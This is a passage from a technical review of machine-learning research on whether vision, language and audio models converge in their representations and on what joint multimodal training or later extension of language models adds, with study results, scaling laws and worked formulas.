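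Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test, so the "local" agreement that survived is about broad categories. Gröger and colleagues didn't test larger collections, so the two sets of results conflict only if "local" is taken to mean "detailed".

Researchers disagree about the global measures. Shi and colleagues argue that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a trend, because the chance level rises with the effective number of dimensions a model uses. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* argues instead that the link between performance and similarity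 appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Whether models converge globally is unsettled, and the answer depends on details of method that most citations of the hypothesis leave out.

Another baseline is an untrained network. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that untrained versions were more alike (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). They infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design and that training makes the models less alike.

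Both scores are uncorrected, and the same work gives averages between 0.83 and 0.90 for trained models in other comparisons. But nearest-neighbour agreement was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). The comparison covers only language models, which all receive the same words, whereas an untrained vision model receives pixels, so the result is little evidence of whether vision and language converge.

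### Does convergence lean towards language?

The measures so far give the same score whichever model comes first, but Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, used one whose score depends on the order. It starts from an item, finds its neighbours in one model, looks up their neighbours in the other model, and counts a success if the original item is among them. Using captions first and pictures second succeeded 57.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 56.6 percent for the opposite order. The caption-first order succeeded more often in 530 of 638 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision models are converging towards the structure of language.

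A gap of about one percentage point, measured on 1,024 pairs, is weak evidence for that conclusion. Their own synthetic tests show that a difference in how tightly two models cluster their items can produce such a gap. The gap also doesn't depend on model size, which is odd if larger models are supposed to be closer to language. The result fits a simpler explanation, that language models cluster these items more tightly. The result doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, who measured how much the models share.

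### From representations to outputs

Similar arrangements of items needn't have similar effects on what a model does. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the effects directly. For each word, they calculated the change to an internal state that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector that the model's last layer uses to score the word, and J describes how small changes at an earlier layer affect the final one, averaged over many inputs. This gives each model a cloud of vectors, one per word. Murphy and Brostow looked for a rotation that maps one model's cloud onto another's while preserving lengths and angles within the part the two clouds share. They fitted it on some words and tested it on others.

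In one test, researchers subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on text alone. They rotated the result and added it to the internal states of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that accepts images, while it processed a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. The researchers repeated this kind of test with several language models and pictures of two objects side by side, applying the change to only one half of each picture. The answer for that half switched in 92 percent of cases.

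Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore tried 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Vectors from language models shifted all 19 in the right direction, but with only 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own vectors. For transfer from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20 percent. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related categories, so much of what transferred was again coarse. The match failed for DINOv2 and its successor, which learn without labels. The classifiers had learned categories that people chose and named, and may have picked up some of the structure of language that way.

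This is better evidence of a usable link than neighbour counts, because it changes what a model outputs. It doesn't overturn the results on large collections, since a rotation can map "elephant" from one model to another even when the two models differ in which of a million elephants they represent as most alike.

### Agreement and accuracy

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that they represent the world accurately. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the inference that they reflect an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* objects that correlations can't settle what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, an internal state that responds to both glass and clear plastic could represent either "glass" or "glass or clear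 plastic". Two models could match perfectly while both represent "glass or clear plastic", and both would then predict that a plastic tumbler will shatter.

Usama and Chang's language models represented problems more similarly when most of the models got them wrong (a CKA score of 0.897) than when most got them right (0.830). Mathematics problems were an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve those problems correctly.

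Models trained on different kinds of data can also share errors that come from people's choices about what to record. Photographers, like writers, seldom record a dropped glass that bounces, so a vision model and a language model could both learn that falling glasses nearly always break. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements, but only if the training data is diverse and loses little information.

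## How is a model trained on text, images and sound together, and what does it gain?

To test whether a model predicts the world better after learning from both pictures and words, researchers use joint pretraining, which means training one model from the start on several modalities together. They then compare that model with one trained only on text. Comparing a vision model with a language model can't settle this question.

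### Turning pictures and sound into sequences

A language model takes in a sequence, so developers first turn each picture into one by cutting it into small squares called patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, has 224 / 14 = 16 patches along each side, or 16 × 16 = 256 in total. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each patch starts out as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

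The simplest way to feed a patch to the model is to multiply those 588 numbers by learned weights, which gives a vector the same length as the model's word vectors. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls this early fusion, because text and pictures share one network almost from the first step. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the picture first.

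Developers can also replace each piece of a picture with an entry from a fixed list of visual codes, known as discrete tokens. The model can then predict pictures the same way it predicts words. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used a list of about 131,000 codes in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. Even a long list loses some detail, so a thick tumbler and a thin one may get the same codes.

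Sound needs an extra step. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni converts a recording into a spectrogram, which lists the strength of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), an encoder then condenses the spectrogram into one vector every 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second. Khandelwal and colleagues used 40 discrete tokens a second instead.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) samples video at one frame per second and encodes each frame as a separate picture. A glass that falls from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so most recordings sampled this way would show the glass on the table and then the shards, with no frame of it in the air. Sampling choices like this one limit what a model can learn about falling.

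The pieces then join the text in one sequence, with markers where each picture begins and ends. The model predicts each word using only what comes earlier in the sequence. But within a picture, Tong and colleagues let every patch draw on every other patch, because a picture has no natural reading order.

### Training on a weighted sum of losses

Each kind of data needs a penalty, called a loss. For text, Tong and colleagues summed the usual next-token loss, −log p, over the tokens to get L(text).

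For pictures, they used flow matching, which teaches a model to turn random noise into a picture. Call the clean, encoded picture z₀ and the noise ε. For a number t between 0 and 1, training mixes the two:

z(t) = (1 − t) ε + t z₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. In between, it moves along a straight line at the constant rate z₀ − ε. The model gets the mixture, the value of t and whatever came earlier in the sequence, and has to predict that rate. Its penalty is the squared error, averaged over many pictures, noises and values of t:

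L(image) = average of ‖v − (z₀ − ε)‖²

where v is the model's prediction. Suppose one number in the clean picture is 0.8 and the noise for it is −0.4. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct rate is 1.2. If the model predicts 1.0, that number adds 0.04 to the penalty.

To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and follows the rates it predicts in 25 small steps. Different noise leads to different pictures, so a model given a frame of a glass tipping over the edge of a table can produce shards in some runs and an intact glass in others. A model trained to predict a single picture with squared error would tend to blur the two outcomes together.

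Training then lowers a weighted sum of both penalties:

L = 1.0 × L(text) + 3.0 × L(image)

The choice of weights affects what the model becomes good at. Tong and colleagues also tried weights that adjust automatically during training. With their usual encoder, a score for how well generated pictures match a description rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but text prediction got slightly worse, with perplexity rising from 15.06 to 15.36. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token. At a perplexity of 15, a model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

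Some joint training doesn't penalize a model for errors in predicting pictures. Shukor and colleagues' models take in pictures but output only text, so they can learn from a picture only if it helps them predict the words around it. Predicting a caption such as "a glass falling off a table" doesn't require a model to work out whether the glass will break, though predicting the next frame of a video sometimes does.

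### What extra data does to text prediction

Most recent multimodal models start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the pictures. To avoid this, Tong and colleagues trained the main network from scratch. Their default model uses about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for each token. They trained one version on 520 billion tokens of text alone, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from raw video without any words, from captioned images, or from both of these plus video labeled with the camera's movements.

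However, the pictures first passed through SigLIP 2, an existing encoder that had already learned from captioned images and stayed fixed throughout. Some of the models' visual knowledge therefore came from outside the experiment. With encoders of this kind, the models also produced pictures that reflected scientific and cultural facts three to four times better than with encoders built for reconstructing images. But the models answered questions about images only somewhat worse when the researchers fed in raw pixels instead, so the encoder can't account for all of their visual knowledge.

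The model trained on text and raw video predicted held-out web pages from the same source as the training text slightly better than the text-only model did. The full mixture did slightly worse than text alone, and text with captioned images did worst of the three mixtures. On Notes, a less familiar collection, all three mixtures did somewhat worse than text alone. The differences were small, but they matter for tracking the world because performance on unfamiliar material is a better guide to how a model will perform when conditions change.

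The multimodal models also trained on twice as many tokens. The comparison shows that a model can train on a lot of video without losing its text skills, but another 520 billion tokens of good text would presumably have improved those skills further. The extra video is easier to justify if good text is running out, as Tong and colleagues believe.

Captions harm text prediction where video does not, and Tong and colleagues suspect the captions' wording is the cause. Captions are short and descriptive, unlike most web pages, and learning them pulls the model's text predictions towards that style. The researchers measured how much three sets of captions differed from ordinary web text, and the two that differed most did more damage to text prediction, especially on Notes. Three sets is a small sample, but other evidence supports this explanation. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026)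 found that transfer between modalities almost vanished for captions, whereas documents that interleave pictures and text behaved much like ordinary text. Tong and colleagues didn't train on interleaved documents, so they may have missed a better source of pictures with words.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on about as many words as a child might hear, allows a similar comparison on a far smaller scale. Entrants in its multimodal track could use at most 100 million words but unlimited images, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The organisers suggested a dataset of half plain text and half captioned pictures, and scored each model both with and without pictures. *Looking to Learn* (2025) explains that one test checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and another checks whether it prefers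 the right caption for a picture.

When the amount of training text is limited to a fixed number of words, every caption replaces ordinary text, so a loss of language skill is more likely. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) combines models to prevent this loss. This suggests that the loss is a practical problem for small models, though it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

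### Questions about pictures

Tong and colleagues also tested whether general data improves a model's answers to questions about images. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual questions and answers, and others on 20 billion of those tokens plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models did better than the one trained only on visual questions and answers.

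Adding plain text to the training data helped models answer questions about pictures, so they can improve at this task without training on more pictures. Many of these questions depend on reading, arithmetic or general knowledge once the model has recognised the objects. The result is good evidence that varied training helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better perception.

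A second experiment better isolates the effect of the images. The researchers gave the text-only model and the model trained on the full mixture the same kind of image encoder, then fine-tuned both on visual questions. The multimodal model did better on average across 16 benchmarks, whichever encoder they used. Both models had learned from the same 520 billion text tokens, so the advantage must come from the additional multimodal data, including its captions.

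Adding text also improved the models' image generation in a grid of smaller runs, which used between 0 and 100 billion tokens each of text and images, but adding images barely changed their text prediction. Tong and colleagues point out that the image tests start from written descriptions, so a model that understands the description better has an advantage.

### Predicting what a robot will see

The navigation experiments come closest to testing whether the model can predict the effects of an intervention. The model gets four frames from a robot's camera and a text description of an action, which specifies how far to move and turn, and it has to produce the view after the move. Because the action is ordinary text, the researchers didn't have to change the network.

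The researchers tested the predictions by using them to plan. Given a picture of the goal, a planner generates 120 two-second sequences of eight actions. The model predicts the frames that would follow each sequence. The planner keeps the five sequences whose final frame looks most like the goal and averages their actions. This process runs three times. The researchers then measured how far the planned path strayed from the one the robot had taken.

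A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of general data planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Raw video helped most, but captioned images and plain text helped too. The researchers then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent. Beyond 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens, more navigation data made almost no difference.

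Tong and colleagues conclude that the ability comes mostly from general training. The results support this, with some qualifications. In the experiment on shares, the remaining data included video clips with written descriptions of physical actions, so the model could also have learned from them how actions change a scene. The test came from RECON, a set of robot recordings that also supplied training data, so it provides little evidence of how the model would perform in places unlike those recorded.

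A robot's recorded movements also reflect the habits of whoever steered it. If drivers always avoided walls, the recordings would contain almost no collisions, and a model could predict safe routes well without learning what happens when the robot hits a wall. The mats that lie only under the tables of families with small children pose the same problem. The task also mainly rewards knowing how a view shifts as a camera moves. It is harder to determine whether video teaches a model how objects fall and break.

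The researchers also gave the model commands in everyday language, such as "get out of the shadow!", and it produced plausible sequences of frames. These are selected examples, so they show that such control is possible but not how often it works.

### How much data does each modality need?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. A common form is

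L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Researchers look for the best split and describe how it changes as the compute budget C grows:

best N ∝ Cᵃ and best D ∝ Cᵇ

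where a and b add up to about 1. Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes at several budgets and found the best size at each. For text, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53. For images, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63. With a hundred times the compute, the best text model would have about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many tokens. The best image model would have only about 5.5 times as many parameters but 18 times as many tokens.

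A joint model has only one size, which can't be ideal for both images and text. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ideal ratio of image data to text data grows 14-fold as models go from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. A developer then has to train on too few images or use a lot of compute on more text than the model needs.

Mixture-of-experts models were a partial remedy. They contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a learned router that picks a few of them for each token, so a model can hold many more parameters without much more computation per token. In this design, the best data exponent for text rose to 0.59, much closer to the 0.64 for images. By the same arithmetic as before, the ratio would grow about tenfold by 1 trillion active parameters, instead of 51-fold.

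Tong and colleagues focused more on measuring this asymmetry than on explaining it. One plausible reason is that text packs many separate facts into few tokens and a model needs parameters to store those facts, whereas neighbouring image patches and video frames largely repeat each other. Consistent with this, far more of their model's experts came to specialise in text than in images, even though training encouraged the router to use all experts evenly. The fixed encoder may also have reduced the number of parameters needed for images, since it had already done part of the object recognition.

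Other laws for joint training don't show the same asymmetry:

| Study and type of model | Data | Parameters (a) | Tokens (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, standard | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues, standard | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues, experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Shukor and colleagues, standard | Average of text and image-text data | 0.53 | 0.47 |
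| Shukor and colleagues, experts | Average of text and image-text data | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, experts | Text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, experts | Images | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, experts | Audio | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found that the best model size and amount of data grow for joint models much as they do for language models. When the mixture had more captioned images, the best balance shifted somewhat towards extra data, which is closer to Tong and colleagues' result. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, for images, model size and data should grow equally.

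The three studies also measure different things. The models output only text in Shukor et al., predict discrete image codes in Khandelwal et al., and remove noise from an encoder's vectors in Tong et al. For mixtures of experts, Khandelwal et al. count every parameter, while the other two studies count only the active ones. The claim that images need more data may hold only for particular ways of encoding images and training on them, so these studies don't establish it for vision in general.

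Shukor and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly measured loss, and that its link to performance on real tasks needs more study. A model's loss on images can fall because it gets better at predicting the texture of a carpet, which doesn't help it predict whether a glass dropped on the carpet will break.

### When modalities get in each other's way

Khandelwal and colleagues ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, and their law includes terms for how one kind of data affects the learning of another. If h is the share of the mixture that comes from another modality, the useful amount of data for the first one is

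effective D = D × exp(v × h)

The other modality helps when v is positive and interferes when v is negative. The estimated v for the effect of images on text is −0.558. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, h is about 0.09, so the text is worth only about 95 percent as much as it would be alone. Text interfered with images to a similar degree.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with Tong and colleagues' finding that training on video does not harm performance on text. Khandelwal and colleagues' image data consists of pictures with captions, and captions caused the harm in Tong and colleagues' experiments. Tong and colleagues' default model also had separate layers for text and images, so the two had less opportunity to interfere with each other. The results are compatible if captions and shared layers cause most of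 the harm, but nobody has tested that explanation by combining the two set-ups.

The effect on images also depends on the task. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated understanding a picture from generating one, text helped with understanding (v = 0.400) and interfered with generation (−0.716). This is more encouraging than the overall figure, because understanding matters more for the proposal that multimodal training makes models more accurate. The generation result still conflicts with the finding by Tong and colleagues that text improved generation.

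Repeated images are a poor substitute for new ones. A second pass over images was worth 63 percent as much as the same amount of fresh data, a third pass 23 percent and a fifth only 3 percent. For audio, a third pass was worth 43 percent. Repetition may hurt mixtures of experts more than other models, so these figures could understate the value of repeated data. Still, a developer who has only a few recordings of some rare event can't make up for the shortage by repeating them many times.

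### What sound adds

In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, training on audio had almost no reliable effect, helpful or harmful, on how well the model handled text or images. Audio suffered most from sharing the network, and images interfered with it much more than they did with text. When audio made up a tenth of the training data, the model handled it about as well as a model with a fifth of the parameters would have. When text made up a tenth, the equivalent was a model with about two-thirds of the parameters.

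Their audio was mostly speech. The same is true of the encoder in Qwen3-Omni, which learned from 20 million hours of recordings, about 90 percent of them for transcribing speech. Even a huge amount of such audio therefore teaches a model mostly about how people talk, and only a little about the sounds of objects, such as breaking glass.

Within that range, joint training does bring gains. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives a word error rate of 1.22 percent on clear English audiobooks, the lowest of the systems tested. The model also identified musical genre correctly 93 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for the best specialised model.

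They also claim, from a comparison of models before final tuning, that it performs no worse on text or images than single-modality models of the same size. Their results for the finished models look less favourable. The standard version scored below its text-only counterpart on 10 of 11 text benchmarks. Most gaps were a few points, but on logic puzzles it scored 76.0 against 90.0. It did better on one mathematics competition, scoring 65.0 against 61.3. The two models also went through different final tuning, so the gaps may not come only from adding sound and images.

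Both this model and its successor started from a finished Qwen language model rather than learning all modalities together from scratch. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the successor then trained on about 2 trillion tokens of audio, more than twice the 0.92 trillion tokens of text it saw at that stage. The two models are evidence that one model can handle every modality well, but they don't show what joint pretraining itself contributes.

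Sharing a model across media doesn't always harm its performance on audio. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) trained a single encoder for images, video and audio. Given a written description, the encoder ranked the right clip of everyday sound first 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent for the best audio specialist. However, it only has to match sounds to descriptions, a much narrower task than predicting what comes next.

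A model may also take in a sound and then fail to use it. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that written descriptions of the audio improved models' answers more consistently than descriptions of the pictures did, and inferred that models often have poorer access to audio than to images. Descriptions from larger models raised the average score from 34.2 to 39.8, but some of that gain may come from details that the smaller model missed entirely.

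### Which domains widened?

The evidence that multimodal training widens what a model can do is strongest for questions about pictures, because researchers compared models that differed in their multimodal training. The evidence is fairly good for predicting how a robot's view changes as it moves, at least in places like those in the training recordings. Models that accept sound handle speech and music well, but no experiment of the same quality isolates the effect of joint training. Text-only skills did not clearly widen, and they became slightly worse on unfamiliar text.

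Joint training can make a model better at one part of a domain and worse at another. The shared encoder in *When Does Sharing Work?* started from an existing image encoder. After joint training, it scored 4.8 points higher on a set of unusually hard photographs but 3.5 points lower on sketches. A developer who tested it only on photographs would have concluded that it had become better at recognising objects in general.

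Models' basic visual skills had expanded much less by early 2026. *BabyVision* (2026) tests abilities that children develop before they can speak, such as telling fine details apart and following an object or a line. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, against 94.1 percent for people, though newer models may do better. The researchers think that models turn what they see into words too early and lose whatever is hard to describe. If so, a model trained on billions of pictures could still miss a hairline crack that affects whether a glass breaks when it falls.

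## Can an existing language model be broadened by adding images and sound later?

Training on text, images and sound together from the start requires a new model, so developers usually extend a finished language model instead. They attach parts that turn images and sound into inputs the model can process, then train it a little further. This costs much less, but the model may only gain a new way to receive questions, without giving correct answers about more of the world.

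### Attaching an encoder

The extension starts with a pretrained encoder. The language model can't use the encoder's vectors directly, because it has only ever processed word vectors, which have a different length and arrangement. Developers therefore put a small network called a connector between the two:

z = ψ(E(x))

Here x is the picture, E is the encoder, ψ is the connector, and z is a sequence of vectors that the language model processes as if they were words. If the encoder describes each patch with 1,152 numbers and the language model takes vectors of 4,096, a single-layer connector needs 1,152 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.7 million, while the language model may have 8 billion.

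Training usually has two stages. In the first, training changes only the connector's weights, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The model gets a picture and predicts its caption, and training adjusts the connector so that its vectors lead the language model to give the correct words a higher probability.

Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, turned 49,000 Wikipedia sentences into speech and into images of printed text, then trained connectors so that four language models could reproduce the sentences from either form. On new sentences, the models got an average of 3.7 percent of characters wrong when working from the images and 10.6 percent when working from the speech.

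In the second stage, developers fine-tune the language model too, often on questions about pictures. Many leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights W,

new W = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the correction holds only about 131,000.

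The parts that developers freeze limit what the model can learn. While the language model stays frozen, its answers to text-only questions don't change, however many pictures the connector learns from. If the encoder also stays frozen and doesn't capture how thick a glass is, no connector can recover that information. To improve the model's text-only answers with pictures, developers have to change what the language model computes, which risks weakening its earlier skills.

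### How earlier skills get lost

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new examples only, but the old skills depend on the same weights. Let g(new) and g(old) be the gradients of the two losses, which list how fast each loss rises as each weight increases. After a small training step of length η on the new examples, the old loss changes by about

−η × g(old) · g(new) / ‖g(new)‖

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, this number is positive and the old skill gets worse. Without old examples in the training data, nothing corrects this decline.

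Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts text, images, audio and video. They compared perception questions, which ask for a single fact from a clip, with reasoning questions, which combine several such facts. A small training step that improved reasoning also lowered the perception loss by 2.08 percent. When they removed the part of the step that lay along the perception gradient, the remaining step kept 81.7 percent of the reasoning gain but lowered the perception loss by only 0.06 percent. Training can therefore improve reasoning while barely affecting perception, at least over one small step.

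A full training run can substantially weaken a model's existing abilities even without adding a new modality. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on written Korean reasoning. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 26.8 to 65.7, but its score on a test of Korean language and culture fell from 84.0 to 78.9.

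Developers often mix earlier kinds of training data into new training so that a model keeps its existing skills. The French company Mistral did this with its smaller reasoning model, making general instructions 10 percent of the fine-tuning data, according to *Magistral* (2025).

### A visual direction in text-only reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether multimodal training changes how a model reasons when there is no picture. They averaged a model's representations of text and its representations of images, then took the direction from one average to the other:

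v = (μ(text) − μ(image)) / ‖μ(text) − μ(image)‖

While the model worked on a text-only problem, they removed some or all of its internal state h along that direction:

new h = h − α (h · v) v

With α = 1, the new state has no component along v. For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v.

In Chameleon-7B, the researchers did this at a single early layer. Accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task, where the model follows written directions. It rose by 5.6 points on a logic task, which asks whether expressions built from "and", "or" and "not" are true. Each task had 250 questions, so the model answered 69 fewer correctly on navigation and 14 more on logic. Zhang and colleagues call the effect "vision-shaped thinking", but they don't claim that the model forms anything like a mental picture.

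Several controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Removing any of 101 random directions had a smaller effect than removing the real one. The researchers also tried removing directions that carried as much of the internal state's energy (its squared length) as the real one. This harmed navigation no more than logic, whereas removing the real direction in the same test harmed navigation 15.2 points more than logic. Removing the real direction at a much later layer made almost no difference, and restoring some of the signal just after the early layer recovered 8 points.

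Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design, to test whether the effect came from training on images. Its navigation score fell by only 2 points, compared with 27.2 in the matching test on Chameleon. They conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Chameleon learned text and images together from the start, so it is not LLaMA with images added. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same direction for the same purpose, and LLaMA could handle navigation with a different one. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that these directions don't transfer between model families.

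The Qwen models are more relevant, because their developers did extend existing language models. Removing a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered scores on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on logic tasks. In the next generation, the difference was about 34 points in the language model and 30 in the multimodal one, but the removal also lowered the language model's scores by about 5 points on every task. Visual training seems to have sharpened something that the Qwen language models had mostly learned without it. Even that is uncertain for the newer generation, because its pretraining data isn't fully public. On a wider set of tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL also lost more points on the less spatial ones, the opposite of what the account predicts.

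The standard method worked in nine of the ten configurations tested and failed for Chameleon-30B. For that model, the researchers first estimated the direction from its table of token vectors or from made-up sequences of image tokens. Removing it had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then estimated the direction again using real images run through the model's own image tokenizer. The new direction differed considerably from the old one, and removing it at the middle layers lowered navigation scores by 33.2 points more than logic scores. A failure to find such a direction may therefore mean only that researchers estimated it in the wrong way. But trying several ways of estimating it also makes a chance effect more likely, so the result for Chameleon-30B needs replication more than the others do.

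All of these tests measure whether a model uses a direction. A text-only model could reach the same accuracy by other means, so the tests don't measure whether images made the model better at navigation.

### The same facts as text, speech and print

Kulshreshtha and colleagues took a different approach and measured whether a model learns written facts better when it gets each one in several forms. They presented every training question as text, as synthetic speech and as black print on a white image, always with the same target answer. At each step, they combined the three losses:

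L = τ log [ (exp(L(text)/τ) + exp(L(speech)/τ) + exp(L(print)/τ)) / 3 ]

When τ is very large, this is a plain average. A smaller τ gives more weight to the form the model does worst on. With τ = 1 and losses of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are about 9, 24 and 67 percent.

The training facts were about invented authors, so the model couldn't have known them already. The researchers then asked reworded questions in plain text and measured how much of the correct answer the model reproduced. Qwen3-Omni's recall was 42.3 percent after training on text alone and 57.5 percent after training on all three forms, a gain of 15.2 points. Four text-only language models, given temporary encoders and connectors for training, gained 17.8 points on average. The researchers removed these parts afterward, so the models still accepted only text.

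The method adds a new form of data but no new observations of the world. A synthetic voice reading "the glass shattered" doesn't include the sound of breaking glass, and if the sentence is false, the speech is false too.

Text alone can also produce much of the gain. Training on the original questions plus one paraphrase of each raised recall to 54.6 percent. Combining paraphrases with all three forms raised it to 73.9 percent, so the forms do add something. But the researchers trained each method until it stopped improving, so the methods may have used different numbers of steps and amounts of compute. They also compared three forms against only two wordings, and a second paraphrase might have narrowed the gap.

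Their own theory suggests that variety matters more than modality. It divides what the model learns from each version of a question into a part tied to the fact and a part tied to the wording or medium. The share of the improvement that carries over to a reworded question is

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 + Π)

where ρ is the share of the surface cues that survive the rewording, and Π rises as training includes more versions with different surface cues. In a simple case where the versions' surface cues are unrelated and equally strong, Π can equal the number of versions. If no cues survive, half of the improvement carries over with one version and three quarters with three. Nothing in the formula requires the versions to come from different modalities.

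The same experiments showed that a model can accept several modalities and still fail to apply in one what it learned in another, which is a problem for any plan to correct models through one kind of data. The researchers used several text-based methods to replace facts in Qwen3-Omni, for instance changing the recorded answer to a question from Mars to the Moon. By their measure of recall, the model gave the new answer 96 percent of the time when they typed the question, 37.5 percent when they spoke it, and 7.4 percent when they showed it as printed text. Training on all three forms raised recall above 99 percent for each.

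### Improving image tasks with text alone

As in joint training, more text can improve a model's answers about pictures, mainly by improving its reasoning. Mistral trained its Medium 3 model, which accepts images, with reinforcement learning on written mathematics and programming problems. According to *Magistral*, the model's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, rose by 5 points to 70 percent. On a harder version that puts the whole question inside the image, the score rose by 12 points to 52.1 percent. The largest gains came on science questions that need reasoning in words.

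Son and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on Korean text. The model improved on two Korean image benchmarks, gaining a lot on questions that needed reasoning and little on simple factual ones.

Cheng and colleagues extended the test to sound and video. Nine models answered simple questions about clips correctly 94.7 percent of the time on average. Accuracy fell to between 62 and 64 percent on new questions that each combined two or three facts every model had already identified correctly.

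To improve this kind of reasoning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on written scripts of videos with multiple-choice questions, then applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of material. They compared the result with training on actual sound and video:

| Training added to the base model | Reasoning score | Perception score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.80 | 77.37 | – |
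| Sound and video | 47.37 | 79.07 | 655 |
| Text only | 49.39 | 76.41 | 284 |
| Text, then a short stage of sound and video | 48.48 | 78.50 | 367 |

Text-only training improved reasoning more than training on sound and video did, at less than half the cost. All seven perception scores fell, but by less than two points each. The fine-tuning stage caused most of the drop, lowering the average to 73.35, and reinforcement learning reversed much of it. A short final stage of training on sound and video then raised perception above its starting level and kept most of the reasoning gain.

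The scripts described real videos, so they still included some observations of the world. But the reasoning score still reached 47.50 when a text-only model invented all the scripts, questions and explanations, so most of the gain didn't depend on new facts about the world. Some of it may have come from practice with similar questions, since the score reached only 41.97 when the same fine-tuning was followed by reinforcement learning on general and mathematical questions. Text and video training also used different fine-tuning datasets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of modality.

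Text-only training sometimes improves perception. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built 926 geometry problems from formal descriptions so that they could test separately whether a model could read facts from a diagram and whether it could solve the same problem from a complete written description. After fine-tuning on text, models read diagrams better. Where their answers had changed from wrong to right, the models wrote phrases such as "Wait" more often, which suggests that they sometimes reconsidered a first impression.

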